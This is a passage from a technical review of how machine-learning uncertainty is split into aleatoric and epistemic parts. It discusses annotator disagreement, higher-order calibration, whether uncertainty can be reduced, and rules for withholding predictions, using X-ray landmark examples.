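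A second experiment is closer to the ambiguous questions on which Tomov and colleagues found that the usual scores fail. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about a given digit of π, such as "that's an even number". Many such statements are true of each digit. Their confidence score divides the probability the model gives a statement by the probability it gives the same statement after it is shown that statement as another person's answer. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, "spelled S E V E N" scored 0.09, "spelled with 5 letters" scored 0.28 and "an even number" scored 0.53. These scores are close to 10%, 30% and 50%, the shares of the ten digits for which the statements are true.

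Discarding statements by this score left no more false ones than the alternatives did, including a method that groups answers by meaning. But the confidence sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and occasionally reached about 10,000 when the first statement was garbled.

The same idea could work for a heatmap. One could give the network one annotator's mark and measure how far its prediction for the next annotator moves. For example, suppose the predicted variance along the chin is 6.25 mm² and the first mark is 3 mm to the left of the prediction. If 4 mm² of the variance is epistemic, the prediction should move 1.9 mm to the left (4/6.25 of the way to the mark). If only 0.25 mm² is epistemic, it should move 0.1 mm.

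### Higher-order calibration

Pairs of labels show how much the true shares vary between images, but not the full distribution of those shares. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) generalise the method to any number of labels per image, k. Their model outputs a mixture of label distributions, such as "half of these images always get label A and half always get label B". An ensemble also produces such a mixture, with one label distribution from each member.

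A model is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all inputs for which it outputs the same mixture, the real label distributions occur in the predicted proportions. For such a model, the aleatoric estimate, which is the average entropy of the mixture's components, equals the average entropy of the real label distributions over those inputs. The epistemic estimate, which is the mutual information, equals the average KL divergence between each input's label distribution and the group's average distribution.

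This condition rules out Tomov and colleagues' counterexample about the fire triangle, in which three models are each certain of a different correct answer. According to that ensemble, two people answering the same question would always agree. If heat, fuel and oxygen are equally common answers, two people agree only a third of the time, so pairs of answers would show that the ensemble is miscalibrated.

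To calibrate an existing classifier, Ahdritz and colleagues group images by the classifier's output and collect k labels for each calibration image. Every image in a group then gets the same new prediction, the collection of vote shares seen in that group. Only the calibration images need several labels, because the original classifier can train on one label per image.

How large k must be depends on the measure of uncertainty. Two labels are enough for Brier entropy, which for two answers is 4p(1 − p), because that is simply twice the chance that two annotators disagree. The usual Shannon entropy needs more, as two invented groups of images show:

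| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' votes | 80/20 on half the images, 20/80 on half | 50/50 on 64% of images, unanimous for A on 18% and for B on 18% |
| Pairs that are AA | 34% | 34% |
| Triples that are AAA | 26% | 26% |
| Quadruples that are AAAA | 20.6% | 22.0% |
| Average entropy (bits) | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Nobody could distinguish these groups with fewer than four labels per image. Ahdritz and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in recovering the whole mixture for a yes-or-no question. The bound shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the number of labels per image, so cutting the error to a tenth could take a hundred times as many labels. In their experiment on CIFAR-10H, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k grew, with a clear gain beyond two labels.

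The guarantee holds only on average over inputs that the model treats alike. In the experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues sorted the images into 100 groups, so an easy image and a hard one in the same group got the same split. The guarantee also applies only to images like those used for calibration, so it would not cover X-rays from a different kind of patient.

Smaller groups make the split more specific but require more labels. Estimating a disagreement rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 400 pairs, so 100 groups would need about 40,000. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to divide a budget between new images and repeat labels. They point out that some labels, such as a patient's health outcome, can't be repeated because the event happens only once.

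### Training directly on disagreement

A simpler approach is to measure how much annotators disagree about each input and train a model to predict that number. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) do this for restaurant reviews in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. Their model predicts what the reviewer says about the food, service, ambiance and noise, then uses these predictions to classify the review. Five small output modules predict each feature, and the variance among their predictions is the epistemic score. The aleatoric score comes from a separate output, which they trained in several ways. The table gives this score's rank correlation with annotators' uncertainty about each feature.

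| How the aleatoric output learns | Correlation |
|---|---|
| From annotators' disagreement labels | 0.785 |
| From a loss that fits the noise without disagreement labels | 0.523 |
| From entropy, without disagreement labels | 0.412 |
| Not trained, with a proxy in its place | 0.356 |

The gap between 0.785 and 0.523 suggests that disagreement labels contain information that a model can't easily get from single labels. The epistemic score's correlation with errors stayed at about 0.28 regardless of the training used.

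But the 0.785 is a correlation with the share of annotators who answered "unknown", which does not really measure disagreement. About half of all labels were "unknown". If a review never mentions noise, every annotator may answer "unknown", and then they agree completely. The output may therefore mainly reflect whether a review mentions a subject. The correlation was indeed highest for noise (0.83), where about three quarters of the answers were "unknown", and lowest for food (0.72), where a quarter were.

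The same network's correlation with disagreement was much lower on two other collections, at 0.445 for hateful posts and 0.198 for emotions. Both correlations were still higher than those of the best method without this training, which reached 0.271 and 0.118.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026), a related paper with the same first author, trains both scores directly. One output learns to predict the entropy of the annotators' answers, which is 0.97 bits if three of five annotators call a feature positive and two answer "unknown". The other learns to predict how far the model's prediction is from the correct label. Both outputs use an internal representation of the text instead of the final prediction, so the proof that a prediction alone can't reveal the split does not apply to them.

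The two outputs have separate parameters, and training one doesn't affect the other, but the target for the epistemic output still includes some ambiguity. If annotators are evenly split and the model correctly predicts 50%, the measured error is still 0.5, because the label is either 0 or 1. The same floor raises the measured error for landmarks. Subtracting the expected disagreement, as Lahlou and colleagues do with noise, would give a better target.

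### One model for each annotator

Researchers can also keep the annotators apart and train a model on each one's labels, as Salari and colleagues did for landmarks.

In *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026) tried it on 100 images of organoids, small clusters of tissue grown from patients' tumours. Two experts marked the living organoids independently on 80 images and together on the other 20, which were the test set. They disagreed a great deal, with one marking about 60 organoids per image and the other about 40.

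Campi and colleagues compared two ensembles of 20 detectors. In one, ten detectors trained on each expert's labels, while in the other, every detector trained on a random mixture of the two sets. The average gap between a detection's confidence and its chance of being correct was 0.08 for the separate detectors and 0.15 for the mixed ones, with similar accuracy. An object that only one expert's detectors find gets an average confidence of at most 50%, which probably explains much of the smaller gap.

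This shows better calibration, but the confidence still combines both kinds of uncertainty, so it doesn't show a successful split. The design would allow one, though. Differences between the two groups' average predictions would estimate the experts' disagreement, and differences among the detectors within each group would estimate epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic estimate would probably be too low here, because all the detectors started from the same pre-trained network and performed almost identically. Two experts are also too few to represent a whole profession.

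### When annotators are not independent

Every method based on pairs assumes that two annotators of the same image have nothing in common except the image, but people who trained together often share habits as well. Suppose half the clinics in a study teach their staff to answer A on a certain kind of ambiguous image, and the other half teach B. If both labels for each image come from one clinic, half the pairs are AA and half are BB. The pattern would be the same if all annotators agreed on each image and the model didn't know which label they would give, so the method would count a difference in teaching as the model's ignorance.

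The same thing happens with landmarks. Suppose marks on the chin have a total variance of 2.25 mm², of which 1 mm² comes from offsets that colleagues at a clinic share. Half the mean squared difference between two colleagues is then 1.25 mm². If the clinic can't be inferred from the X-ray, the missing 1 mm² counts as model error even when the model predicts m perfectly. Whether this offset is reducible depends on whether the researcher may record the clinic. Comparing pairs of labels can't reveal an offset shared by every annotator in the study.

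Shared information has the same effect as shared training. Johnson and colleagues used this deliberately in a simulated task where experts cross a frozen lake and can see which patch of ice is unsafe. The model trained on pairs of expert routes that avoided the same patch, but the patch was hidden from the model half the time. When it was hidden, the method rejected routes across the lake because the experts had information that the model lacked. Similarly, if two radiologists have both read the patient's notes, their labels would raise the estimated epistemic uncertainty of a model that is given only the X-ray. That estimate is correct if the model could be given the notes, but misleading if the aim is to measure how ambiguous the image is.

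Annotation software can also make labels dependent on each other. The two experts in Campi and colleagues' study both corrected the output of the same detector, much as the readers in Seibold and colleagues' study started from the same suggested points.

Drawing each pair from different clinics and hiding automatic suggestions would reduce the problem. If the data record who gave each label, researchers can also look for groups of similar annotators. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models similar experts as sharing a source of random variation, and its algorithm recovered the groups correctly in artificial data.

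### Estimating ambiguity from a handful of labels

Most collections have only a few labels per image, so the measured disagreement is itself uncertain. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, define ambiguity as the chance that two annotators give different answers. If annotators may also answer "can't solve", the share who do so is added:

ambiguity = share of "can't solve" + (1 − that share) × chance that two people who do answer disagree.

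If 20% of annotators can't solve the task and the rest split evenly between two answers, the ambiguity is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The obvious estimate puts the observed vote shares into this formula, but it is too low on average. With n votes and no "can't solve" option, it captures only (n − 1)/n of the true ambiguity, which is half of it for two annotators. Klugmann and Kondermann instead calculate how plausible each possible label distribution is, given the votes and a prior assumption. For two answers, a votes for A, b votes for B and a prior that treats every split as equally likely, the expected ambiguity is

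2(a + 1)(b + 1) / ((n + 2)(n + 3)).

| Votes | Ambiguity from observed shares | Expected ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 50 to 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Five matching votes are therefore weak evidence that everyone agrees. After a four-to-one vote for A, the 90% interval for the share of all annotators who favour A runs from 42% to 94%. With so few votes, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If most images in a collection are clear, a prior that treats every split as equally likely will exaggerate their ambiguity, and a prior fitted to the votes on the whole collection would be better.

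The spread of landmark annotations is at least as hard to estimate from one image. If marks along the chin are Gaussian, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured value with three annotators, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with eleven. A few marks per X-ray can therefore be used to train a model or check it over hundreds of images, but they are too few to establish how ambiguous the landmark's position is in any one image.

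## The view that what is irreducible depends on what may be changed

When several annotators mark the same X-ray, their marks show how much they disagree, but not whether that disagreement could be reduced. A clearer instruction or a second X-ray might bring the marks closer together and remove some of the uncertainty that had counted as irreducible. On this view, calling uncertainty aleatoric means little without specifying what must stay fixed, such as the instruction or the number of X-rays.

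The argument predates its use in machine learning. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen wrote in 2009 that the two terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree and add an example from classification. Two classes overlap when a model sees only one measurement of each object, and in the overlap even the best model can only give probabilities. Adding a second measurement separates the classes completely, which more examples with only the first measurement could not do. *JUCAL* (2026), on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, also notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

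Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that extra measurements usually increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. A second view of the jaw could help annotators agree but still make a model's predictions worse if few patients in the training set had both views.

The definition of aleatoric uncertainty through p* is relative in the same way, because p* describes how annotators label one image under one set of instructions. A different image or different instructions would give a different p*. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) compares the question of whether an uncertainty is reducible to the old dispute between statisticians who treat probability as a long-run frequency and those who treat it as a degree of belief, because the answer depends on what one counts as knowledge.

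### What the spread at the chin consists of

Part of the spread at the chin comes from intra-observer variability. Inter-observer variability has two sources. One orthodontist may always put the tip further along the bone than a colleague does because they learned different definitions of "tip". People also have to guess where the image is blurred or edges overlap, and they guess differently. If these causes are independent, their variances add. The following budget is invented, but its total matches the standard deviation of 1.5 mm used in earlier examples.

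| Part of the spread along the chin (invented) | Variance (mm²) | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent differences between annotators | 1.50 | A sharper definition of the point |
| One annotator's scatter from day to day | 0.50 | Averaging repeated marks by the same person |
| Different guesses about what the image does not show | 0.25 | A second view or a better image |
| Total | 2.25 | |

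A definition that removed all the consistent differences would cut the standard deviation from 1.5 mm to 0.87 mm. A perfect second view would cut it only to 1.41 mm, and having each annotator mark the X-ray four times and report the average would cut it to 1.37 mm. All three changes together would leave 0.35 mm. So almost all of this "irreducible" uncertainty is reducible, but collecting more X-rays with the same kind of marks would not reduce it.

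A researcher could measure such a budget by asking each annotator to mark the same 100 X-rays twice, some weeks apart. Half the mean squared difference between a person's two marks on the same image estimates the day-to-day scatter. Each person's average deviation from a large panel estimates their offset, here with a standard error of about 0.07 mm. The remaining spread comes from different judgments about individual images.

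Repeated marks also separate an annotator's reliability from disagreement between annotators. If one orthodontist marks a chin at +2.0 and later at +2.1 mm, and a colleague marks it at −2.0 and −1.9 mm, both are very reliable but they disagree by about 4 mm. In a second pair, one person marks +2 and then −2 mm, and the other marks −2 and then +2 mm. Their averages are identical, but neither is reliable. The first marks alone show the same 4 mm gap in both pairs. More careful annotators would help in the second pair but not in the first.

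The most useful remedy depends on the landmark. A second view would help little with the chin, because the bone is just as smooth from another angle. It should help much more with the lower jaw (L2), where a three-dimensional scan would separate the two overlapping halves.

A sharper definition can also move the uncertainty elsewhere. Orthodontists could define the tip as the most forward point of the chin when the head is level, and a computer could then find it on a traced outline. But the point would depend on how level the head was. If the chin is an arc with a radius of 10 mm, tilting the head by 5° moves the most forward point 0.87 mm along the bone. Agreement is therefore not enough to justify a definition, since an instruction to ignore the tilt would produce almost perfect agreement on a point that still depended on it.

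### Evidence that some disagreement can be removed

The clearest evidence comes from segmentation, in which annotators outline an object instead of marking a point. In *That Label's Got Style*, Zepf, Petersen and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when annotators use different tools or follow different instructions. One of their collections has 651 images of single cells, each with three outlines that follow the edge in detail and three that are looser. Two of the researchers who drew the outlines did every cell in both styles, so much of the difference between the styles must come from the instructions rather than the people.

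Most models cannot tell a difference in outlining style from real ambiguity in the image, so Zepf and colleagues gave their networks the style of each outline as an extra input. The table shows how much larger the predicted areas were, on average, than the areas inside the detailed outlines. These results are for a network that can produce many plausible outlines of the same image. The second collection consists of images of skin lesions.

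| Training | Excess area, cells (pixels) | Excess area, skin lesions (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| All outlines, style not given | 370 | 6,019 |
| Detailed outlines only | 584 | 4,879 |
| All outlines, style given | 43 | 311 |

For the cells, the drop from 370 to 43 is far larger than chance would explain. The lesion result is much weaker, since the test set had only 22 detailed outlines and the errors varied by thousands of pixels. Something besides the mixture of styles must also contribute, because the network trained only on detailed outlines overestimated the cells even more than the one trained on all the outlines. This may be because it had half as many outlines to train on.

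The change removed the difference between styles from the aleatoric uncertainty, although the images and outlines stayed the same. The only new information was a label recording how someone had drawn each outline. Recording who marked each chin would likewise remove annotators' offsets from the aleatoric uncertainty. In the invented budget, knowing the annotator would reduce the variance of a mark from 2.25 mm² to 0.75 mm².

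The evidence for landmarks is less direct. Salari and colleagues trained one network per annotator and found a correlation of 0.82 between the networks' spread and the annotators' own spread. This suggests that annotators differ consistently, because random day-to-day scatter has no consistent pattern for a network to learn. But networks also differ more from each other when they train on noisier marks, so landmarks with a large random scatter could produce the same correlation.

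The 400 cephalograms from the 2015 competition allow a better check, because the same two radiologists marked all of them. Their average difference on a landmark, taking direction into account, measures the shift between them. With the invented figures for the chin, this average would have a standard error of 0.06 mm, so a consistent shift of 0.25 mm would be easy to detect. Subtracting the shift would show how much disagreement was left, but not which radiologist had interpreted the definition better.

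### Disagreement as the ground truth

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a fault to remove. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when experts keep disagreeing for good reasons, the distribution of their answers is itself the ground truth, so a majority vote discards part of the right answer. If a photograph reasonably looks like a cat to some people and a dog to others, a model that reports 100% for "cat" misrepresents it.

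They compared two ways of training the same small classifier. Soft-label training uses the full set of annotators' vote shares as the target, such as 60% and 40%, while hard-label training uses only the majority answer. The datasets cover whether one sentence follows from another (ChaosNLI), how polite a text is (POPQUORN), and what a photograph shows (a selection of difficult images from CIFAR-10H). The table gives accuracy against the majority answer and KL divergence from the annotators' votes, for which lower is better.

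| Collection | Votes per item | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, hard labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, hard selection | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the votes on all three collections without a significant loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but in their table that is the reduction for the photographs alone. The other two reductions are 13% and 16%, so the average is 20%.

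They also conclude that models trained this way are uncertain "precisely where humans are", which is too strong. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which accounts for only 8% of the variation. On the photographs, it rose from 0.35 to 0.49.

The experiment also can't show that the disagreement was legitimate. A model trained on vote shares should predict vote shares better, whether the votes differ because of real ambiguity, unclear instructions or carelessness. Singh and colleagues' case for treating votes as the truth therefore depends on their examples. It is most convincing for politeness, since no hidden fact about a text could show that half the readers were wrong to find it rude.

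Landmarks are a mixed case. Where the two halves of the jaw overlap in the side view, a scan would show where the bone is, so an annotator who guessed badly was mistaken. But nothing about the bone determines which of two reasonable readings of the chin's "tip" is correct. A model meant to predict what the next orthodontist will mark should reproduce the whole distribution of marks, including the effects of annotators' habits. If the model is instead meant to measure the jaw consistently over several years, it should use a single definition, and annotators' offsets from it would be errors.

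The argument therefore depends mostly on the disagreement being lasting. Disagreement that remains after a clear definition, repeated marking and the best available image can reasonably be considered the truth about an ambiguous point. For most collections, no one has tested whether the disagreement would remain under those conditions.

### Seven schools and four quantities

Recent critics say the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have become too vague to be useful. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, list seven schools of thought about what the words mean and show that some give opposite answers even in very simple cases.

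Mutual information is at its maximum for someone torn evenly between "everyone says A" and "everyone says B". Counting the plausible models that are left would instead put the epistemic uncertainty close to its minimum, and measuring how much similar training data the model has seen could give either answer.

The same conflict arises at the chin. If a model assigns equal probability to two spots 4 mm apart as the location of the tip, the variance is 4 mm². If it spreads the probability evenly over the 4 mm stretch between them, the variance is only 1.33 mm², although the model has ruled out much less. The variance is the better guide to how far off the predicted point may be. The number of remaining possibilities may matter more for deciding how much more labelling to do, because one or two good marks could settle a choice between two spots.

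Kirchhof and colleagues' other main case is a model too simple for its data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. One school calls the resulting error aleatoric because more data will not remove it, while another calls it epistemic because a better type of model would. The choice matters because a researcher who regards the error as irreducible may never try a better model.

For example, all five networks in an ensemble might place the tip of an unusual jaw 2 mm too far along. If networks of that type would still make this mistake after training on unlimited X-rays, the first school would count the resulting 4 mm² of squared error as aleatoric. Under the definition that uses p*, only the annotators' 2.25 mm² is aleatoric.

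One of the seven schools, which Kirchhof and colleagues trace to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only to say which uncertainties a practitioner intends to reduce. This resolves the conflict, but the split would then depend on the practitioner's plans, so nobody could determine it from a model's output. Kirchhof and colleagues are mainly concerned with chatbots, where a follow-up question can clear up an ambiguity that had looked irreducible.

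In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two terms are too few because researchers want to know at least four things: how uncertain the model is, how much more data would change that, how well the model predicts, and how widely the data themselves vary. Here are the four quantities for the unusual jaw, where the annotations scatter by 1.5 mm and the networks have learned a spread of 2.5 mm.

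| Quantity | Value (mm²) |
|---|---|
| Variance the model predicts | 6.25 |
| Fall in that variance with unlimited data | 4 if more such jaws would correct the error, 0 if this type of network cannot learn them |
| Mean squared distance from annotators' marks | 6.25 |
| Variance of annotators' marks | 2.25 |

The ensemble formula counts the whole 6.25 as aleatoric, which hides both the annotators' smaller scatter and any gain from more data. Stating the four quantities separately avoids this confusion but does not make them easier to estimate. The second in particular requires a forecast of what the model would learn.

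### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

Robin Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves part of the criticism as a theorem. Its example has two regions. All the training data come from the first, where each label is decided by a fair coin toss. In the second, every label equals a hidden value, 0 or 1, which the training data give no information about. The task is to predict a label in the second region.

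The prediction is 50/50, and the mutual information between the label and the hidden value is 1 bit, so by the usual measure, all the uncertainty is epistemic. But no amount of training data from the first region would reduce it, while one label from the second would remove it. Young concludes that no classification can define epistemic uncertainty both as mutual information and as the part that disappears with more training data.

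For the chin, the second region could be a new clinic whose staff follow one of two conventions, 3 mm apart. If the training X-rays come from other clinics whose habits are unrelated to the new clinic's choice, a hundred thousand more X-rays from them would not help determine which convention it follows. If the new clinic's staff scatter by 1.5 mm around their convention, inferring it from a single one of their marks would be wrong 16% of the time. Averaging four marks, each from a different person there, would reduce this to 2%.

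Young also shows that a little overlap between the regions barely helps. In the noiseless example, if one training case in 10,000 comes from the second region, 1,000 further cases still leave an expected 0.90 of the original bit. Enough data of the same kind would eventually remove the uncertainty, but calling it reducible would mislead anyone who can collect only a limited amount.

Young therefore proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data from the same source would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. This is an improvement for someone deciding where to collect labels, because an ordinary epistemic score would flag the new clinic's X-rays without showing that the labels must come from that clinic.

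Defenders of the usual definition can answer that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some kind of data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, for example, already count the wrong choice of model type as epistemic, although more data would not fix it. Young replies that this concedes the point, because the defenders must then say which kind of data. The reply is fair against methods that take it as proof that a score is epistemic if the score falls with more training data.

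Young's categories are also relative, however. Aleatoric uncertainty is whatever would remain if someone knew the hidden value, and the researcher decides what that value includes. The offset from an individual annotator's habit is aleatoric if the value includes only the clinic's convention, but epistemic if it includes each annotator's habit.

Another of Young's examples shows how new information can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Two fair coins are tossed separately, one hidden and one to be predicted. Knowing the hidden coin's result would not help predict the other, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about the other coin is aleatoric. Then a sensor reports whether the two coins match. Anyone who also knew the hidden coin's result could now work out the other, so the same bit has become epistemic. Young describes this as data creating epistemic uncertainty, but the total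 uncertainty is still 1 bit.

Adding anonymous annotator codes to a collection of chin X-rays has a similar effect. An annotator's offset, which would otherwise be part of the noise, can then be estimated from a few of that person's marks, even if it is unknown at first because the annotator is new to the collection.

### Naming the resource

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, propose that researchers should always say which resource would reduce an uncertainty. They borrow three resources from statistical learning theory, which divides a model's avoidable error as follows:

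avoidable error = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

More computation can reduce the optimisation error, which arises when training stops short of the best fit to the data. More data reduce the estimation error, and a more flexible type of model reduces the approximation error.

For each resource, Alamri and colleagues track changes in two quantities. *Grounding* is the distance between the model's predictions and the true probabilities. The *uncertainty gap* is how much more or less uncertain the model is than the true probabilities warrant. A model can improve on one without improving on the other.

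They tested this on an artificial yes-or-no task with known probabilities and a curved boundary between the classes, repeating every run 100 times. A flexible network with little training data was far from the truth and too confident. With more data, its predictions improved and its uncertainty increased, contrary to the common assumption that more data always makes a model more certain.

By contrast, a simple model that could only draw a straight boundary stayed more uncertain than it should have been, however much data it had. Very narrow neural networks were also too uncertain with 20,000 training examples, and making them wider removed the excess. Someone who had varied only the amount of data would have mistaken this excess for noise.

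Making the network wider could also hurt. With 200 examples, a very narrow network and a very wide one were equally far from the truth, but the narrow one was too uncertain and the wide one too confident. Neither a network's uncertainty nor its width was enough to show how good its predictions were.

These results depend on knowing the true probabilities, as Alamri and colleagues acknowledge for grounding. On real X-rays, the same accounting would need many marks per image. Their list of resources also omits the changes that matter most at the chin. Computation, data and flexibility all bring a model closer to p*, but the whole 2.25 mm² in the invented budget lies within p*, so only a different instruction, a different image or more information about the annotators would reduce it.

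Alamri and colleagues describe *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier, 2026) as arguing that the distinction is always relative to a stated set-up, which may allow more data, additional features or a richer type of model. On that view, the critics' examples show flaws in particular formulas, not in the distinction. For instance, the ensemble formula gives the wrong answer on the unusual jaw, but it still makes sense to ask how much a better network could improve.

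The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Alamri and colleagues accept that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have a meaning once the set-up is clear, and Sale and colleagues accept that the same uncertainty can change category when the set-up changes. They still disagree about whether researchers will state the set-up if they keep the old terms. Many have not, and usage also varies. Singh and colleagues call lasting disagreement between annotators "epistemic", while most of the field would call it aleatoric.

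A clear statement for the chin would be that annotators' marks scatter by 1.5 mm given one side view, the current instruction and no record of who made each mark. A reader could then see which changes might reduce the scatter. A clinic that can't take a second X-ray would still treat any scatter due to the single view as fixed, while a hospital with a scanner would not.

Such a statement can only list changes that someone has thought of. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose rubber seals failed on a cold morning in 1986. The engineering analysis gave too little weight to the seals' behavior outside the tested temperature range, and making the same analysis more precise would not have corrected that. Likewise, if nobody has considered that patients tilt their heads, the effect of the tilt will look like noise in the position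 of the chin.

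## The view that errors can be caught without the split

A clinic that only has to decide which predictions to use needs to know how wrong each one is likely to be. It may not care whether the disagreement over the chin point can be reduced, because a point 3 mm out of place distorts the measurement equally whatever the cause. On this view, a good score for total uncertainty is enough. The argument is strongest when the penalty for withholding a prediction is fixed.

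### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and withholding an answer has a loss of c. If the model's top answer has probability q of being right, using it has an average loss of 1 − q. The best policy is therefore to withhold whenever q is at most 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it in its general form. With c = 0.2, the clinic uses answers that are more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require knowing q exactly. For example, the clinic would use the answer whether q was 0.88 or 0.96.

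Catching errors does not require separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose every model in an ensemble gives answer A a probability of 70% on one image, while on another image half the models give it 100% and half give it 40%. The average is 70% for both images. If the models are a fair sample of what could be true, A is wrong 30% of the time on both kinds of image, so a clinic should treat them alike.

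The same holds for log loss. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) writes the optimal rule in terms of the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the true probabilities p*. The expected loss is the entropy of p* plus that divergence, so a bit of annotator disagreement adds as much to the loss as a bit of model error. The earlier model that gave A 90% when annotators were evenly split had an expected loss of 1.74 bits, 1 bit of it from disagreement. A model that gives A 30% when every annotator would answer A also has an expected loss of 1.74 bits, all of it from the model's own error, so Chow's rule withholds both predictions or neither.

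When the target is a set of coordinates, the rule is to withhold a prediction if its expected squared error exceeds the penalty for withholding it. *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (2023) tests whether the variance of the label at a given point exceeds that penalty. This variance is only the aleatoric part of the expected error, which is enough when the model has so much data that its own error is negligible. With less data, the model's error has to be added.

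Chow's rule specifies the probabilities that a score should estimate, but it assumes they are known and gives no way of estimating them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues that found the rule did poorly when the probability estimates were well off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, calls the rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. For example, if a model reports 90% on unusual jaws but is right on only 60% of them, a clinic with c = 0.2 will keep all those predictions, with an average loss of 0.4 each instead of the 0.2 from rejecting them.

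### When a second opinion helps

The other assumption is that withholding a landmark carries a fixed penalty. This is reasonable if the clinic leaves the measurement out of the report or orders a different test. But a withheld landmark usually goes to a person, who also makes errors, and those errors are largest where annotators disagree most.

Suppose the reviewer comes from the same pool as the annotators, and the clinic measures error as the squared distance to the mark of another, independent annotator. If the model's prediction is a distance b from the average mark m, its expected squared error is b² + tr Σ. The reviewer's mark and the other annotator's mark each scatter around m with covariance Σ, so the reviewer's expected squared error is 2 tr Σ. Review therefore reduces the error only if

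b² > tr Σ.

Measuring error from m would subtract tr Σ from both sides, so the condition would not change. Given the spreads measured on the cephalograms, review is worthwhile on L2 (the lower jaw) only when the model is more than 2.7 mm from m, while on L4 (the tip of the incisor) the threshold is only 0.7 mm.

The following five predictions are invented, but they use those spreads. All the errors are in mm².

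| Landmark and model's distance from m | Expected error without review | Expected error after review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 4 mm | 23.08 | 14.16 | −8.92 |
| L2, 2 mm | 11.08 | 14.16 | +3.08 |
| L2, 0 mm | 7.08 | 14.16 | +7.08 |
| L4, 2 mm | 4.52 | 1.04 | −3.48 |
| L4, 1 mm | 1.52 | 1.04 | −0.48 |

The rows are in order of total uncertainty. If the clinic has time to review three predictions and takes the top three, the total error is 1.24 mm² higher than with no review. Reviewing the first, fourth and fifth instead would reduce it by 12.88 mm².

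Ranking by the model's own error alone doesn't solve the problem either. The second and fourth predictions are both 2 mm from m, but review makes one worse and the other better. The gain from review is b² − tr Σ, while total uncertainty is b² + tr Σ, so a clinic that knows only the total can't work out the gain.

Yes-or-no questions behave the same way. If 60% of annotators would answer A and the model answers A, another annotator will contradict the model 40% of the time. Two annotators will contradict each other 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). With c = 0.2, Chow's rule sends the image to a reviewer, which raises the chance that another annotator will contradict the answer from 40% to 48%. Replacing the model's answer with one reviewer's helps only when the model has picked the minority answer.

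*When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026), on combining several people's outlines of a structure in a medical scan, recommends human review of an "ambiguous band" of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) where the combined probability is near 50%. The band covers 16.8% of voxels at a 95% confidence level and only 0.2% at 80%. Review makes sense for the artificial images in that experiment, which have a true boundary that another vote helps to locate. On a real scan, the band may mark places where experts disagree about where the edge should go, and one more expert would mostly add another opinion.

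There are three ways to make review more useful. The first is to use a panel. With the average of three reviewers, the model needs to be only 1.5 mm from m on L2 for review to help, and with a very large panel any model error is worth correcting. The second is to use a better source of information, such as a CT scan that separates the two halves of the jaw. The third is to average the reviewer's mark with the model's prediction instead of replacing the prediction. If the reviewer's mark gets the weight b²/(b² + tr Σ), review never increases the expected error, and the gain is b⁴/(b² + tr Σ). For a model error of 2 mm, the gain is 1.4 mm² on L2 and 3.5 mm² on L4. Choosing the weight and the best cases to review still requires knowing both b² and tr Σ.

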